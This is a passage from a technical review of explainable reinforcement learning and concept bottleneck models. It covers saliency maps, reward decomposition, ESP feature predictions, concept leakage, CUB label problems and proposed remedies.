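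Even careful researchers can read too much into a saliency map. The maps for a *Pong* agent showed that it depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that it was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. They may be right, but their method blurs only the current frame, and this agent has a memory, so it could have been relying heavily on where the ball was a moment earlier.

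Saliency maps also take little extra work to produce. Simonyan and colleagues needed no labels beyond those used to train the classifier. Greydanus and colleagues considered explanations built on hand-crafted features impractical for agents that must learn from pixels. Alan Fern co-wrote both that paper and the later defence of designed features. The two positions are compatible because the defence covers applications where the features exist or are reasonably easy to get.

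Sometimes people only need to know a location, as when a doctor asks which part of a scan to look at again. Simonyan and colleagues entered a contest for drawing boxes around objects, using gradient maps from a network that had never been given an object's position in training. Their error rate of 46.4% was higher than the winner's 29.9%, but lower than the 50.0% of their own entry from the year before, which had been trained on marked positions.

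### Maps over objects and concepts

One way to narrow the gap is to hide whole objects instead of patches. A program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored templates, paints over it in the background colour, and measures how much the agent's valuation of its actions changes. The result can be put in words, such as "the enemy mattered more than the ball". But someone has to supply the templates, which involves a small amount of feature design. The result also doesn't identify which property of the object mattered. The *Amidar* results on enemy distance came from maps of this kind, which could show that an enemy mattered but not whether its distance did.

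Saliency maps of single concepts can show what a network responded to as well as where. *Grad-CAM* can produce a map for any output of a network, so if a network had an output for "yellow beak", the map could show where in the picture it found one. Most networks have no such output, but their inner units may respond to recognisable things. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes network dissection, which checks how well each unit picks out regions that people have labelled with a concept, including objects, parts, textures and colours. If a unit that matches "yellow" responds to the goldfinch's wing, the viewer learns both where and what, provided that the network uses that unit in its decision. Labelling concepts takes work, much as defining features in advance does, but people can do it after training, so it doesn't restrict what the network learns. The network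 can still learn from thistles, for example, though the method can identify them only if someone has labelled them.

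## An agent that values actions through designed features

Lin and colleagues' agent computes its decisions from its named features alone, so nobody has to check afterwards whether it decides through them. It is a version of a common kind of reinforcement learning agent.

Such an agent estimates a *Q-value* for each possible action, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its policy (its rule for choosing actions). Later rewards count for less in this total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 counts as 99 if it comes one step later. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Saying that it "prefers" one action to another means only that the first has a higher Q-value.

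Because a Q-value is a single number, it doesn't show what the expected reward consists of. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The Q-values don't show whether swerving scores higher because it brings the car closer to the goal or because it avoids an obstacle.

This detail may be impossible to recover from the Q-values later. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove this with a small example in which two routes from the same starting point both end in a reward of 2. The starting point is worth 2 either way, so nobody can tell from its value which route the agent will take. They conclude that developers have to collect the information while training the agent.

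Watching the agent play would show its route, but not necessarily what it had learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experience, and it stopped drawing cards early because it had learned to overestimate the risk of going over 21. Simulated games would show the true risk, not the overestimate that led the agent to stop.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

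The method that Juozapaitis and colleagues propose, *reward decomposition*, learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The reward in Lunar Lander is already a sum of several types. There is a bonus for landing safely, a penalty for crashing and a cost for using each kind of engine. There are also "shaping" rewards, which guide the agent while it learns, for staying upright, slowing down, getting closer to the pad and touching the ground with the legs. Reward decomposition keeps the types apart and adds their Q-values to get the overall one:

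Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

To explain a preference, the developer subtracts the rejected action's Q-value from the chosen action's for each type. The differences add up to the overall preference.

These differences are useful only if all the separate Q-values describe the same future. An earlier method, HRA, trained each one as if the agent would go on to pursue that type of reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in Cliffworld, a grid containing gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, where reaching the treasure ends the game. In the cell just below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right into a wall until the game ended. The separate Q-values showed that it did this because any move that did not end the game was credited with extra gold. The Q-value for gold was trained as if the agent would go and fetch it, but the agent never did, because it faced the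 same choice at the next step and moved into the wall again.

Their own algorithm updates the Q-value for every type on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest *total*. They prove that each separate Q-value converges to the correct one for the best policy when a table stores the values for every action in every state.

The separate values also showed that, near the pad, the lander agent preferred the main engine to doing nothing almost entirely because of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. Surprisingly, the landing bonus and crash penalty hardly affected this decision or most others. Developers add shaping rewards to help an agent learn, so they would want to know if those rewards were determining most of its decisions. The HRA version had also learned positive values for some penalties, which makes no sense. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this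 error to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights.

Reward decomposition requires a reward that divides into meaningful types, and many rewards do not. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns one point for every step until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or 500 steps have passed. That point cannot be split into informative parts, although a person could easily describe what makes a push good or bad.

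### Predicting features instead of rewards

Lin and colleagues extend the idea from rewards to features. They use *generalized value functions*, which predict the future total of any quantity in the way that a Q-value predicts the future total of reward. For a feature f, the prediction is

Q_f(s, a) = expected value of f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feature's value at the current step, f₁ is its value at the next step, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose f is 1 when the main engine fires and 0 otherwise. If the engine fires for three steps, starting now, and never again, the total with γ = 0.99 is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 2.97. If f is instead the change in altitude at each step, the total is roughly how far the ship will rise or fall.

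In the *embedded self-prediction* (ESP) model, one network makes these predictions for all the features. A second network, the combining function C, turns the list of predictions into a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

C's only inputs are predictions about the agent's own future behaviour, which explains the model's name. Setting γ to zero removes the future from the formula and leaves C(F(s, a)), which is the older practice of using features directly as inputs. Reward decomposition is another special case, in which the features are the types of reward and C adds them using known weights. A learned C can combine the predictions in other ways, for example by giving fuel savings almost no value when a crash is likely.

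Lin and colleagues suggest choosing features by starting with simple facts about how a game ends, such as whether the ship landed safely. The designer then adds variables that describe the game's state or go into its reward. A variable with a few natural regions can become a set of true-or-false features, such as "pole angle in the safe range". The totals of these features measure how long the agent will spend in each region. Other variables can become features that record how much the variable changes at each step. Most of the lander's eight features correspond closely to terms in the game's reward function, so the game's programmers had already done much of the design work.

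The model can learn good Q-values from features that explain nothing. If the only feature were the reward, C could output the prediction unchanged, and the agent would learn as well as any other agent. Every choice would then be explained by saying that the agent expected more reward from it.

### Training on a moving target

ESP-DQN, the training algorithm, is a variant of DQN, a standard way to train a network to estimate Q-values. The agent plays the game, usually taking the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes a random one. It stores a record of each step, which contains the situation s, the action, the reward r, the features F and the next situation s′. The algorithm repeatedly draws a random batch of records and adjusts both networks towards these targets:

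target for the feature predictions: F + γQ′_F(s′, a′)

target for the Q-value: r + βQ′(s′, a′)

The action a′ is the best one in the next situation, and β is the discount factor for reward. Q′_F and Q′ are copies of the networks that lag behind the ones in training.

The lag helps because the training is circular. The feature network predicts what will happen under the agent's policy, but the policy depends on the Q-values, which C computes from the feature predictions. An improvement in C can therefore change the agent's behaviour and make correct feature predictions wrong. When the feature network adjusts, C's inputs change and C has to adjust again. Targets from a slowly changing copy keep the two networks from having to readjust to each other at every step.

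Training towards the Q-value target updates only C, not the feature network. The features are therefore more likely to keep their stated meaning, because errors in predicting reward never train the feature network to encode extra information under the label "tilt". However, the feature network's own mistakes might happen to carry useful information, and C can use any pattern in its inputs.

The features also have to carry enough information. If the lander's only feature were fuel use, then two actions that used the same amount of fuel would get the same Q-value, even if one led to a landing and the other to a crash. Lin and colleagues call their formal requirement *Bellman sufficiency*. A Bellman backup recalculates a prediction from what happens at the current step plus the discounted prediction for the next one. Write B[Q] for the backed-up Q-values, B_F[Q_F] for the backed-up feature predictions,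 and h for a function that rounds predictions so that they fit in a finite table. The features are Bellman sufficient if, for any two pairs of situation and action (s, a) and (x, y),

h(B_F[Q_F](s, a)) = h(B_F[Q_F](x, y)) implies B[Q](s, a) = B[Q](x, y)

If two actions have the same features after a backup, they must also have the same value after it. This condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible ESP model with those features, including badly trained ones. Lin and colleagues do not try to prove that it holds for the features in their games, and rely on experiments instead.

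They do prove that a simplified version of the algorithm converges if the condition is met. This version stores its feature predictions in one table and the values of C in another. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, its policy becomes optimal with probability 1. The feature predictions also come within any chosen margin of their true values. The copies must stay fixed long enough between updates for the feature predictions to settle, because until then the entries that C is learning keep shifting.

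The theorem guarantees only that some finite interval between updates is long enough. Whether the result holds when the copies update at every step is an open problem. The theorem does not cover neural networks, so it guarantees nothing about the agents in the experiments. Ordinary DQN has no general guarantee either.

### From a preference to an explanation

If C were a weighted sum, each feature's contribution to a preference would be its weight multiplied by the difference between its predictions for the two actions. But when C is nonlinear, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so Lin and colleagues apply integrated gradients to C. They use the predictions for the rejected action as the baseline and accumulate gradients in 30 steps from there to the predictions for the chosen action. The choice of baseline is somewhat arbitrary for a photograph, but not here,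 because someone who asks why the agent fired the main engine rather than the left one has already specified which action to compare against.

For example, suppose C multiplies the number of soldiers an action will produce, x₁, by the damage each will do, x₂. The chosen action has predictions (3, 2) and a value of 6. The rejected action has predictions (1, 1) and a value of 1, so the preference is 5. Along the straight line from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the gradient of C with respect to the number of soldiers is x₂, which rises from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. The number of soldiers differs by 2, so it contributes 3. The gradient with respect to damage is x₁, which rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2. Damage differs by 1, so it contributes 2. The contributions add up to the full preference of 5, so the explanation is sound.

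As with pixels, other divisions would be just as sound. Increasing the number of soldiers first, while each still does 1 point of damage, adds 2 to the value. Increasing the damage afterwards, with three soldiers, adds 3. These contributions also add up to 5, but they make damage look more important than the number of soldiers, so soundness doesn't determine which feature was the main reason for a preference.

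A chart with dozens of contributions would be hard to read, so Lin and colleagues also compute a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of positive contributions that together outweigh all the negative ones. The algorithm adds positive contributions from the largest down until their sum exceeds the negative total. If four features contribute +6, +3, −2 and −1.5, the negatives total 3.5, so the first feature alone is the minimal sufficient explanation.

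Juozapaitis and colleagues, who had earlier used such sets for types of reward, also list the main disadvantages that make every reason in the set necessary. With contributions of +4, +3, −5 and −1, both positives are needed to outweigh the negatives. Only the −5 needs to be listed, because it already outweighs the +4, the larger of the two positives.

The short version leaves out real advantages, such as the +3 in the first case. "Sufficient" also refers only to the arithmetic. In the soldier example, the number of soldiers contributed 3 to the preference, but increasing only that number would have raised the value by 2. The contributions often don't predict what would happen if one feature changed.

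### Results in three games

The experiments used Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Tug of War, a game that Lin and colleagues built inside the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Tug of War has two lanes, each with one player's base at one end and the opponent's at the other. Every 30 seconds, each player picks a lane and buys buildings that produce troops, which march towards the enemy automatically. Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings and Banelings beat Marines. The first player to destroy a base wins, and if nobody has done so after 40 rounds, the player whose base has the lowest health loses. An agent may have thousands of possible purchases and is rewarded only for winning.

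| Game | Reward | Designed features |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | One point per step | 8 safe or unsafe regions, or 12 mostly based on changes in position, angle and speed |
| Lunar Lander | Landing, crashing, fuel and shaping | 8, including tilt, velocity and safe landing |
| Tug of War | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | 17 on damage to bases and how the game ends, or 131 that add money, troops and fighting between them |

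Lin and colleagues compared ESP with two ordinary DQN agents. DQN-full had the same two networks as ESP, joined in the same way, but they did not train its middle layer to predict features. Vanilla DQN had only the combining network, which took the game's raw variables as input. They trained each agent ten times from different random starting points.

ESP matched the ordinary agents in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and needed about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, it matched or beat them. The ESP agent with 17 features consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% and learned more steadily than the one with 131.

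DQN-full consistently failed to learn Tug of War with 17 units in its middle layer. Lin and colleagues suspect that passing all the information through 17 numbers was too severe a restriction, and DQN-full did learn with 131 units, though more slowly than ESP. But ESP also passed its information through 17 numbers, and it won almost every game. Specifying what those numbers should represent seems to have made the task easier. In this game, at least, designed features helped the agent learn as well as helping people understand it.

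However, the comparison does not show how well a network of ESP's full depth could play Tug of War without the narrow middle layer, because vanilla DQN was a smaller network than ESP and DQN-full had that layer. The high win rate was also against the single opponent that the agent trained with.

In Cart Pole, the feature prediction errors rose before they fell, because an agent that drops the pole at once has a very predictable future. The agent with 131 features still made some impossible predictions, such as negative numbers of surviving troops. Lin and colleagues suggest changing the output layer to prevent this.

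### Two mistakes and their explanations

When the agent fired the falling lander's main engine instead of doing nothing, the difference in velocity alone was enough to explain the preference, as a player would expect. Two cases in which the agent chose badly are more informative.

In Cart Pole, the cart was near the right edge of the track and still moving right, with the pole almost upright. The agent sensibly pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then mirrored the state by reversing the sign of every number in it, so the cart was about to run off the left edge. The agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again. The minimal sufficient explanation consisted of keeping the pole upright, so the agent was giving too much weight to the pole and too little to the edge. The researchers infer that the agent had rarely been in this position during training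 and needed more practice on the left side of the track.

The mirror test exposed this mistake without the explanation, since anyone could see that the agent pushed the wrong way. The explanation gave a likely reason for it, which suggested what to change in training.

In the other case, a Tug of War agent faced an opponent it had not trained against. A large enemy force was attacking in the bottom lane, and the agent had enough money to defend that lane. It bought a single Baneling building there and lost the base. Lin and colleagues compared this purchase with a larger one in the same lane. The explanation showed that the agent did predict a better defence from the larger purchase. But it valued the small purchase more because of the damage it expected Banelings to do in the top lane, where it could spend the money it saved. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost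 to such an attack in training, and they recommend training against more varied opponents.

This mistake would be hard to show with a saliency map over the battlefield. The map might highlight the top lane, but it could not show that the agent was saving money for an attack there. The explanation could show this because someone had defined a feature for the damage that each kind of troop does to each base.

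Both diagnoses would be more convincing if Lin and colleagues had trained the agents on the missing situations and reported that the mistakes disappeared. They published explanations for only nine game situations, which they chose themselves, so readers cannot tell from these how often an explanation would mislead. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, had already tested the simpler reward bars on non-experts, but Lin and colleagues did not test ESP this way. They also took all of their features ready-made from simulators.

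ESP's explanations also stop at the feature predictions. They can show that the agent fired the main engine because it predicted a safer landing, but not how the ship's position and speed led to that prediction. The feature network computes the prediction from the raw variables through several layers of unnamed numbers, so this step is as opaque as it would be in an ordinary network.

### Extensions and alternatives

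Some later research suggests that splitting an agent's value into parts can reduce performance unless developers take precautions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) applied reward decomposition to agents with continuous controls, such as walking robots, in eight simulated tasks. A straightforward implementation performed significantly worse than an ordinary agent.

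MacGlashan and colleagues needed two corrections to recover the lost performance. Their base algorithm keeps two estimates of each Q-value and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating. Choosing the lower estimate separately for each type of reward made the total too low, so they took the values for all types from whichever estimate had the lower total. The second correction dealt with types of reward that pushed the network's weights in conflicting directions. With both corrections, the agent slightly outperformed the ordinary one overall, though its scores varied more. The researchers studied sums of rewards, not ESP's learned combinations, but both methods require a network to make many predictions instead of one.

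They also measured how much each type of reward influences a decision by removing it and checking how much the preferred action changes. A type of reward can make up most of a Q-value and still have no influence if the agent receives the same amount of it whatever action it takes. Comparing two actions, as ESP does, cancels these constant amounts.

A feature's predicted total also does not show *when* anything will happen. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) criticise both reward decomposition and ESP for this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. Their method predicts the probability of each named event at every future step. They tested it on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would probably refuel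 first and reach the passenger only after about 18 steps. A single total for "refuelling" would show that the plans differed, but not the order of events.

Splitting an agent's value estimate by time does not always require designed features. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proves that the expected total of future rewards equals the sum of the rewards expected at each step. A developer can therefore split an ordinary Q-value into "reward now", "reward in one step" and so on without defining anything new. This is a small counterexample to the claim that explanations without meaningful features must be pictures over the input, though the split shows only when the agent expects reward, not what will earn it.

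Other researchers have dropped the requirement that the agent use the predictions to choose its actions. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out that reward decomposition needs a specially designed agent and reward function, so it cannot explain an agent that is already trained. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead trains separate models to estimate how each source of reward affects the states that the agent expects to pass through. These models don't restrict how the agent works, but the agent doesn't use them to choose its actions, so the explanations, unlike ESP's, may not reflect how it chose.

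The taxi's event predictions also come from separate models, and Ruggeri and colleagues could check them against exact probabilities because the game is small. The mean squared errors were below 0.001 for every event, but the worst errors were much larger, especially for actions the agent would not have chosen. For one event, the largest error in predicted probability, averaged over ten training runs, was 0.78 for those actions and 0.28 for the chosen ones. These errors matter because a contrastive explanation always depends on a prediction for a rejected action. Lin and colleagues also tested ESP's predictions for rejected actions, but they reported only average errors, so a few explanations could still have been badly wrong.

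## Concept bottlenecks and whether their concepts mean what they say

Lin and colleagues took their features from simulators, but for photographs or X-rays, people have to label the features in a set of training images. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used such labels in *Concept Bottleneck Models* to train networks that first estimate a list of named concepts, then make a prediction from those estimates alone.

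With a *concept bottleneck model*, a developer can say that a knee got a severe arthritis grade because the joint space looked narrow. A doctor who disagrees about the joint space can correct that estimate and see whether the grade changes. But the explanation and the correction are useful only if the score labelled "narrow joint space" reflects only the joint space.

### From image to concepts to verdict

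The model consists of two networks. The concept network g turns an image x into a list of concept scores, and the verdict network f turns those scores into the answer:

verdict = f(g(x))

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using 36,369 knee X-rays. It first predicts ten concepts that radiologists had graded, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing. In the other, it identifies 200 species of bird in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as "black wing" as its concepts.

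They compared three ways of training the two networks. Let c be the true concept labels and y the correct verdict, and let L_C and L_Y be penalties for errors in the concepts and the verdict.

- Independent training: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential training: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and then f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training: g and f together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c).

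In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives g's estimates only once the model is in use. In sequential training, f learns from g's estimates, so it can adjust to g's systematic errors. Joint training trains f and g together, so errors in the final prediction also change g. The number λ sets the weight given to the concept labels, and if it is zero, the result is an ordinary network.

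| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Network that predicts concepts alongside the verdict | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee data. On the bird data, joint training came within three percentage points of the ordinary network, but the other two training methods did clearly worse. The network in the last row had the lowest error on the bird data, but correcting its concepts would not change its prediction.

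Koh and colleagues also tried to find the same concepts in an ordinary network after training, by fitting a linear model to its activations. The linear model got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck, and was also less accurate on the knee concepts. These results favour naming concepts before training, although there are other ways to look for them afterwards.

The bottleneck also made the model less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, so that each species always appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and no single background predicts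 it well. A bottleneck would therefore be less likely to rely on the background to identify a bird.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a birdwatcher photographs a black-billed cuckoo and the model identifies it as a yellow-billed cuckoo. In the bird models, f gives each species a total that is a weighted sum of the concept scores. To keep the example small, say that a yellow bill adds 2 points to the yellow-billed cuckoo's total and takes 2 from the black-billed cuckoo's, and that a black bill does the reverse. All the other concepts together give each species 5 points. Because of glare on the bill, the model scores "yellow bill" at 0.7 and "black bill" at 0.2:

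yellow-billed cuckoo: 5 + 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.2 = 6

black-billed cuckoo: 5 − 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 = 4

The birdwatcher reads the list of concepts, notices the mistake and sets "yellow bill" to 0 and "black bill" to 1. This correction is called an *intervention*. It changes the totals to 3 and 7, and the prediction to the black-billed cuckoo. The birdwatcher only needed to know the colour of the bill, not the species.

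In the experiments, a program supplied the correct values in place of a person. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, though only after several corrections. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, because a real person would sometimes misjudge a concept.

Interventions helped the independent models most, since their verdict networks had learned from true concept values. In the other bird models, the verdict network receives raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no particular score means "definitely black". Koh and colleagues used a score near the top of the range seen in training for "present" and one near the bottom for "absent". For one joint knee model, trained with a very small λ, replacing the concept estimates with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate.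 The verdict network had evidently learned to use information in the scores other than the concepts.

### How a score can carry more than its concept

*Leakage* is information about the answer that passes through a concept's score without belonging to the concept. Imagine a model with a single concept, "yellow wing", that has to tell apart two species, A and B, which both have yellow wings. The concept is equally true of both, so the model should be reduced to guessing. But suppose g gives every photograph of species A a score of 0.70 and every photograph of species B a score of 0.71. Then f can compute

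1,000 × (score − 0.705)

which is −5 for species A and +5 for species B. The model identifies every bird correctly, and the user sees a wing that is about 70% likely to be yellow in both cases.

Joint training rewards this trick. The usual penalty for a yes-or-no prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so lowering a concept score from 0.71 to 0.70 adds about 0.014. Koh and colleagues set λ, the weight on the concept penalty, to 0.01 for the birds, which reduces this increase to 0.00014. The trick lowers the penalty for the final prediction from 0.69, the value for guessing, to less than 0.01.

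Intervention also stops working. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wing is yellow and sets the score to 1, f computes +295 and chooses species B for every bird.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for this effect by training knee models with only one concept each. A model given the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the single score clearly carried much more information than its concept. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors close to those of the model given the true value. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that only independent training may work as intended.

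Leakage can occur even when g is trained without the verdict. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a concept network to say whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They then trained a separate network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always "no", and the accuracy should have been 50% but was 69%.

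The concept network had received no information about odd and even, but its scores varied with the shape of the digit, even when the answer was always "no". The score for "4" closely tracked the main way the images differed. That difference alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The verdict network learned to use this variation in the scores.

Lin and colleagues' agents have the same kind of safeguard, which therefore cannot guarantee that their features carry only what the labels say.

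Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts leaves something out. Mahinpei and colleagues generated artificial data with three unrelated yes-or-no facts, where the correct answer was "yes" if at least two were true. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network given the true values of two facts scored 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with concepts for the same two facts scored 0.999, because its two concept scores also carried information about the third. Adding a spare, unnamed unit did not help, since it often failed to learn the missing fact. If a hiring model had to estimate its features from a CV, other scores could still carry information about gender even if gender were left off the list.

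### What the bird labels can support

Most of the evidence about concept bottlenecks comes from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on these models and found that 72 used CUB. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the accuracy on this dataset comes from the concepts.

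The first problem is that the labels don't always match the photographs. For each photograph, one crowdworker recorded the bird's attributes. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled "black wing", every crow gets that label, including one whose wings are out of sight. Males and females of a species also get the same labels, even if their colours differ.

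The species labels match the crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs about 82% of the time. Among the labels that crowdworkers were most certain of, the figure is 84%. A network that reproduced the crowdworkers' labels exactly would therefore score about 82% when tested on the species labels. The concept bottleneck in the audit scored 95%, so it must predict attributes that are typical of the species but do not appear in the photograph's own labels. In principle, a network could recognise the species first and then look up all 112 concepts. The explanation would then present the concepts as reasons for a classification from which they had been derived.

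Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the species from only the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the concept bottleneck. Some of this gap is legitimate, because the labels contain mistakes and omit details visible in the photographs, such as the exact shade of a wing labeled only "red".

To find out where the rest came from, they limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. They then measured how often a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores.

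| Area available to each concept score | Concepts predicted correctly | Species identified from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patches 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patches 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information about species came from outside the small patch that would show a wing bar or leg colour. The drop from 72% to 43% probably overstates the problem, because a small patch also excludes legitimate evidence such as the bird's shape. The networks also differed in more than patch size.

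Small patches let researchers trace a score to the exact place it came from. That place was close to the right part of the bird 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but only 18% of the time for concepts about the body, because the scores for the body usually came from the head. A bird's head is very distinctive, so when every bird of a species has the same labels, the model can predict all of them from the head. Training on the labels for individual photographs raised the figure for the body to 46%.

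Earlier studies had seen signs of this in saliency maps. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. The problem may extend beyond birds. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), a model trained on chest X-rays with shared labels for each class had very similar maps for all its concepts.

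A birdwatcher who corrects "striped wing" after looking at the wing may therefore be changing a number that the model uses as evidence about the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not test whether this makes interventions less effective. The criticism of shared labels also doesn't apply to the knee X-rays, where the radiologists' labels can differ between two knees with the same grade, but the knee models still leaked under joint training.

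### Remedies and their prices

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the verdict network. Scores of 0.70 and 0.71 both become 1, so the trick with the two yellow-winged species fails. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer. Models with unrounded scores were still highly accurate, while rounding lowered accuracy to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

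Rounding concepts usually lowers accuracy on real tasks. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the loss under independent training to the two networks being unable to adapt to each other. Rounding also doesn't fully prevent leakage, because a pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify a species. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of their bottleneck, the share of birds they could identify from the scores fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. With labels for individual photographs, it fell from 57.2% to 52.1%.

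When every photograph is labelled separately, training no longer favours recognising the species first. In the audit, this labelling lowered the bottleneck's own accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2%. Better labels might recover some of the lost accuracy, but they would cost money.

Another approach is to penalise leakage during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that also predict each internal unit from its own concept. This prediction will be poor if the unit holds information beyond its concept, so training can discourage the extra information. The model may then lose any accuracy that depended on it.

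Mahinpei and colleagues suggest penalising information that different concepts share, provided the concepts are independent. This condition is hard to meet with birds, because a bird with a black wing often has a black tail too. Penalising the information that the wing and tail scores share would discourage correct answers.

Developers can also restore accuracy with a *side channel*, an extra connection that carries unnamed information from the image to the final prediction. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), this makes models with rounded concepts more accurate but sacrifices interpretability and the ability to intervene. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a side channel can undermine interventions, because it may still carry the model's original estimate of the bill's colour after the birdwatcher corrects it.

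A concept embedding model has a similar weakness, because it represents each concept by a list of internal numbers as well as the score that users see. Saralajew and colleagues trained one on the labels for individual photographs, and it identified 67.5% of the birds. They could identify only 52.2% of the birds from the displayed scores but 68.6% from the internal numbers, so much of the decision depended on information that users couldn't see. In a version trained on the species labels, blurring the part of the bird that a concept described changed the model's identification in 19% of cases. The concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would have given users little idea why the identification changed.

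Some researchers defend a certain amount of leakage. Saralajew and colleagues agree with Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who argues in a 2026 paper that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need extra information to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. On this view, leakage is acceptable if developers know where in the model that information is. This is reasonable for a tool whose users mainly want accuracy, but its developers can no longer claim that the named concepts fully explain the prediction.

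### When the concepts could be anything

Many newer models avoid hand labelling. A language model writes the list of concepts, and a vision-language model, trained to match pictures with text, scores how well each concept fits an image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) found that the concepts in some of these models make almost no difference to accuracy.

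The reason is simple algebra. These models represent an image as a list of numbers z. They multiply z by a table of weights W_c to get the concept scores, and multiply those by another table W_f to get the verdict:

verdict = W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z = Wz

Multiplying by two tables in a row is equivalent to multiplying by one combined table, W. With enough concepts, training can produce whatever W works best, regardless of what the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues got over 85% accuracy on photographs from 100 categories using terms from Roman law as the concepts, and again using random strings of letters.

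The proposed remedy is to add a step between the image and the concept scores that algebra cannot simplify away, in this case setting negative values to zero. With this change, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The bottleneck reached 82.3% accuracy with sensible concepts, compared with 91.3% for a classifier with no bottleneck. Training the bottleneck to imitate that classifier raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 85.5%.

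The remedy makes the choice of concepts matter, but it does not stop leakage. After a 25-point drop, the model that uses random strings as concepts still has an accuracy of about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. Tapli and colleagues say the models trained by imitation need further checks for leakage.

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) instead limit the number of concepts available at each step, noting that random concepts work better as their number approaches the length of the list z. Their model sorts an image through a tree of small decisions, each with its own few concepts, so a question about vehicle doors should have little influence on the choice between two cats. They report less leakage than in an ordinary bottleneck, with the same accuracy.

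### Tests where the true rule is known

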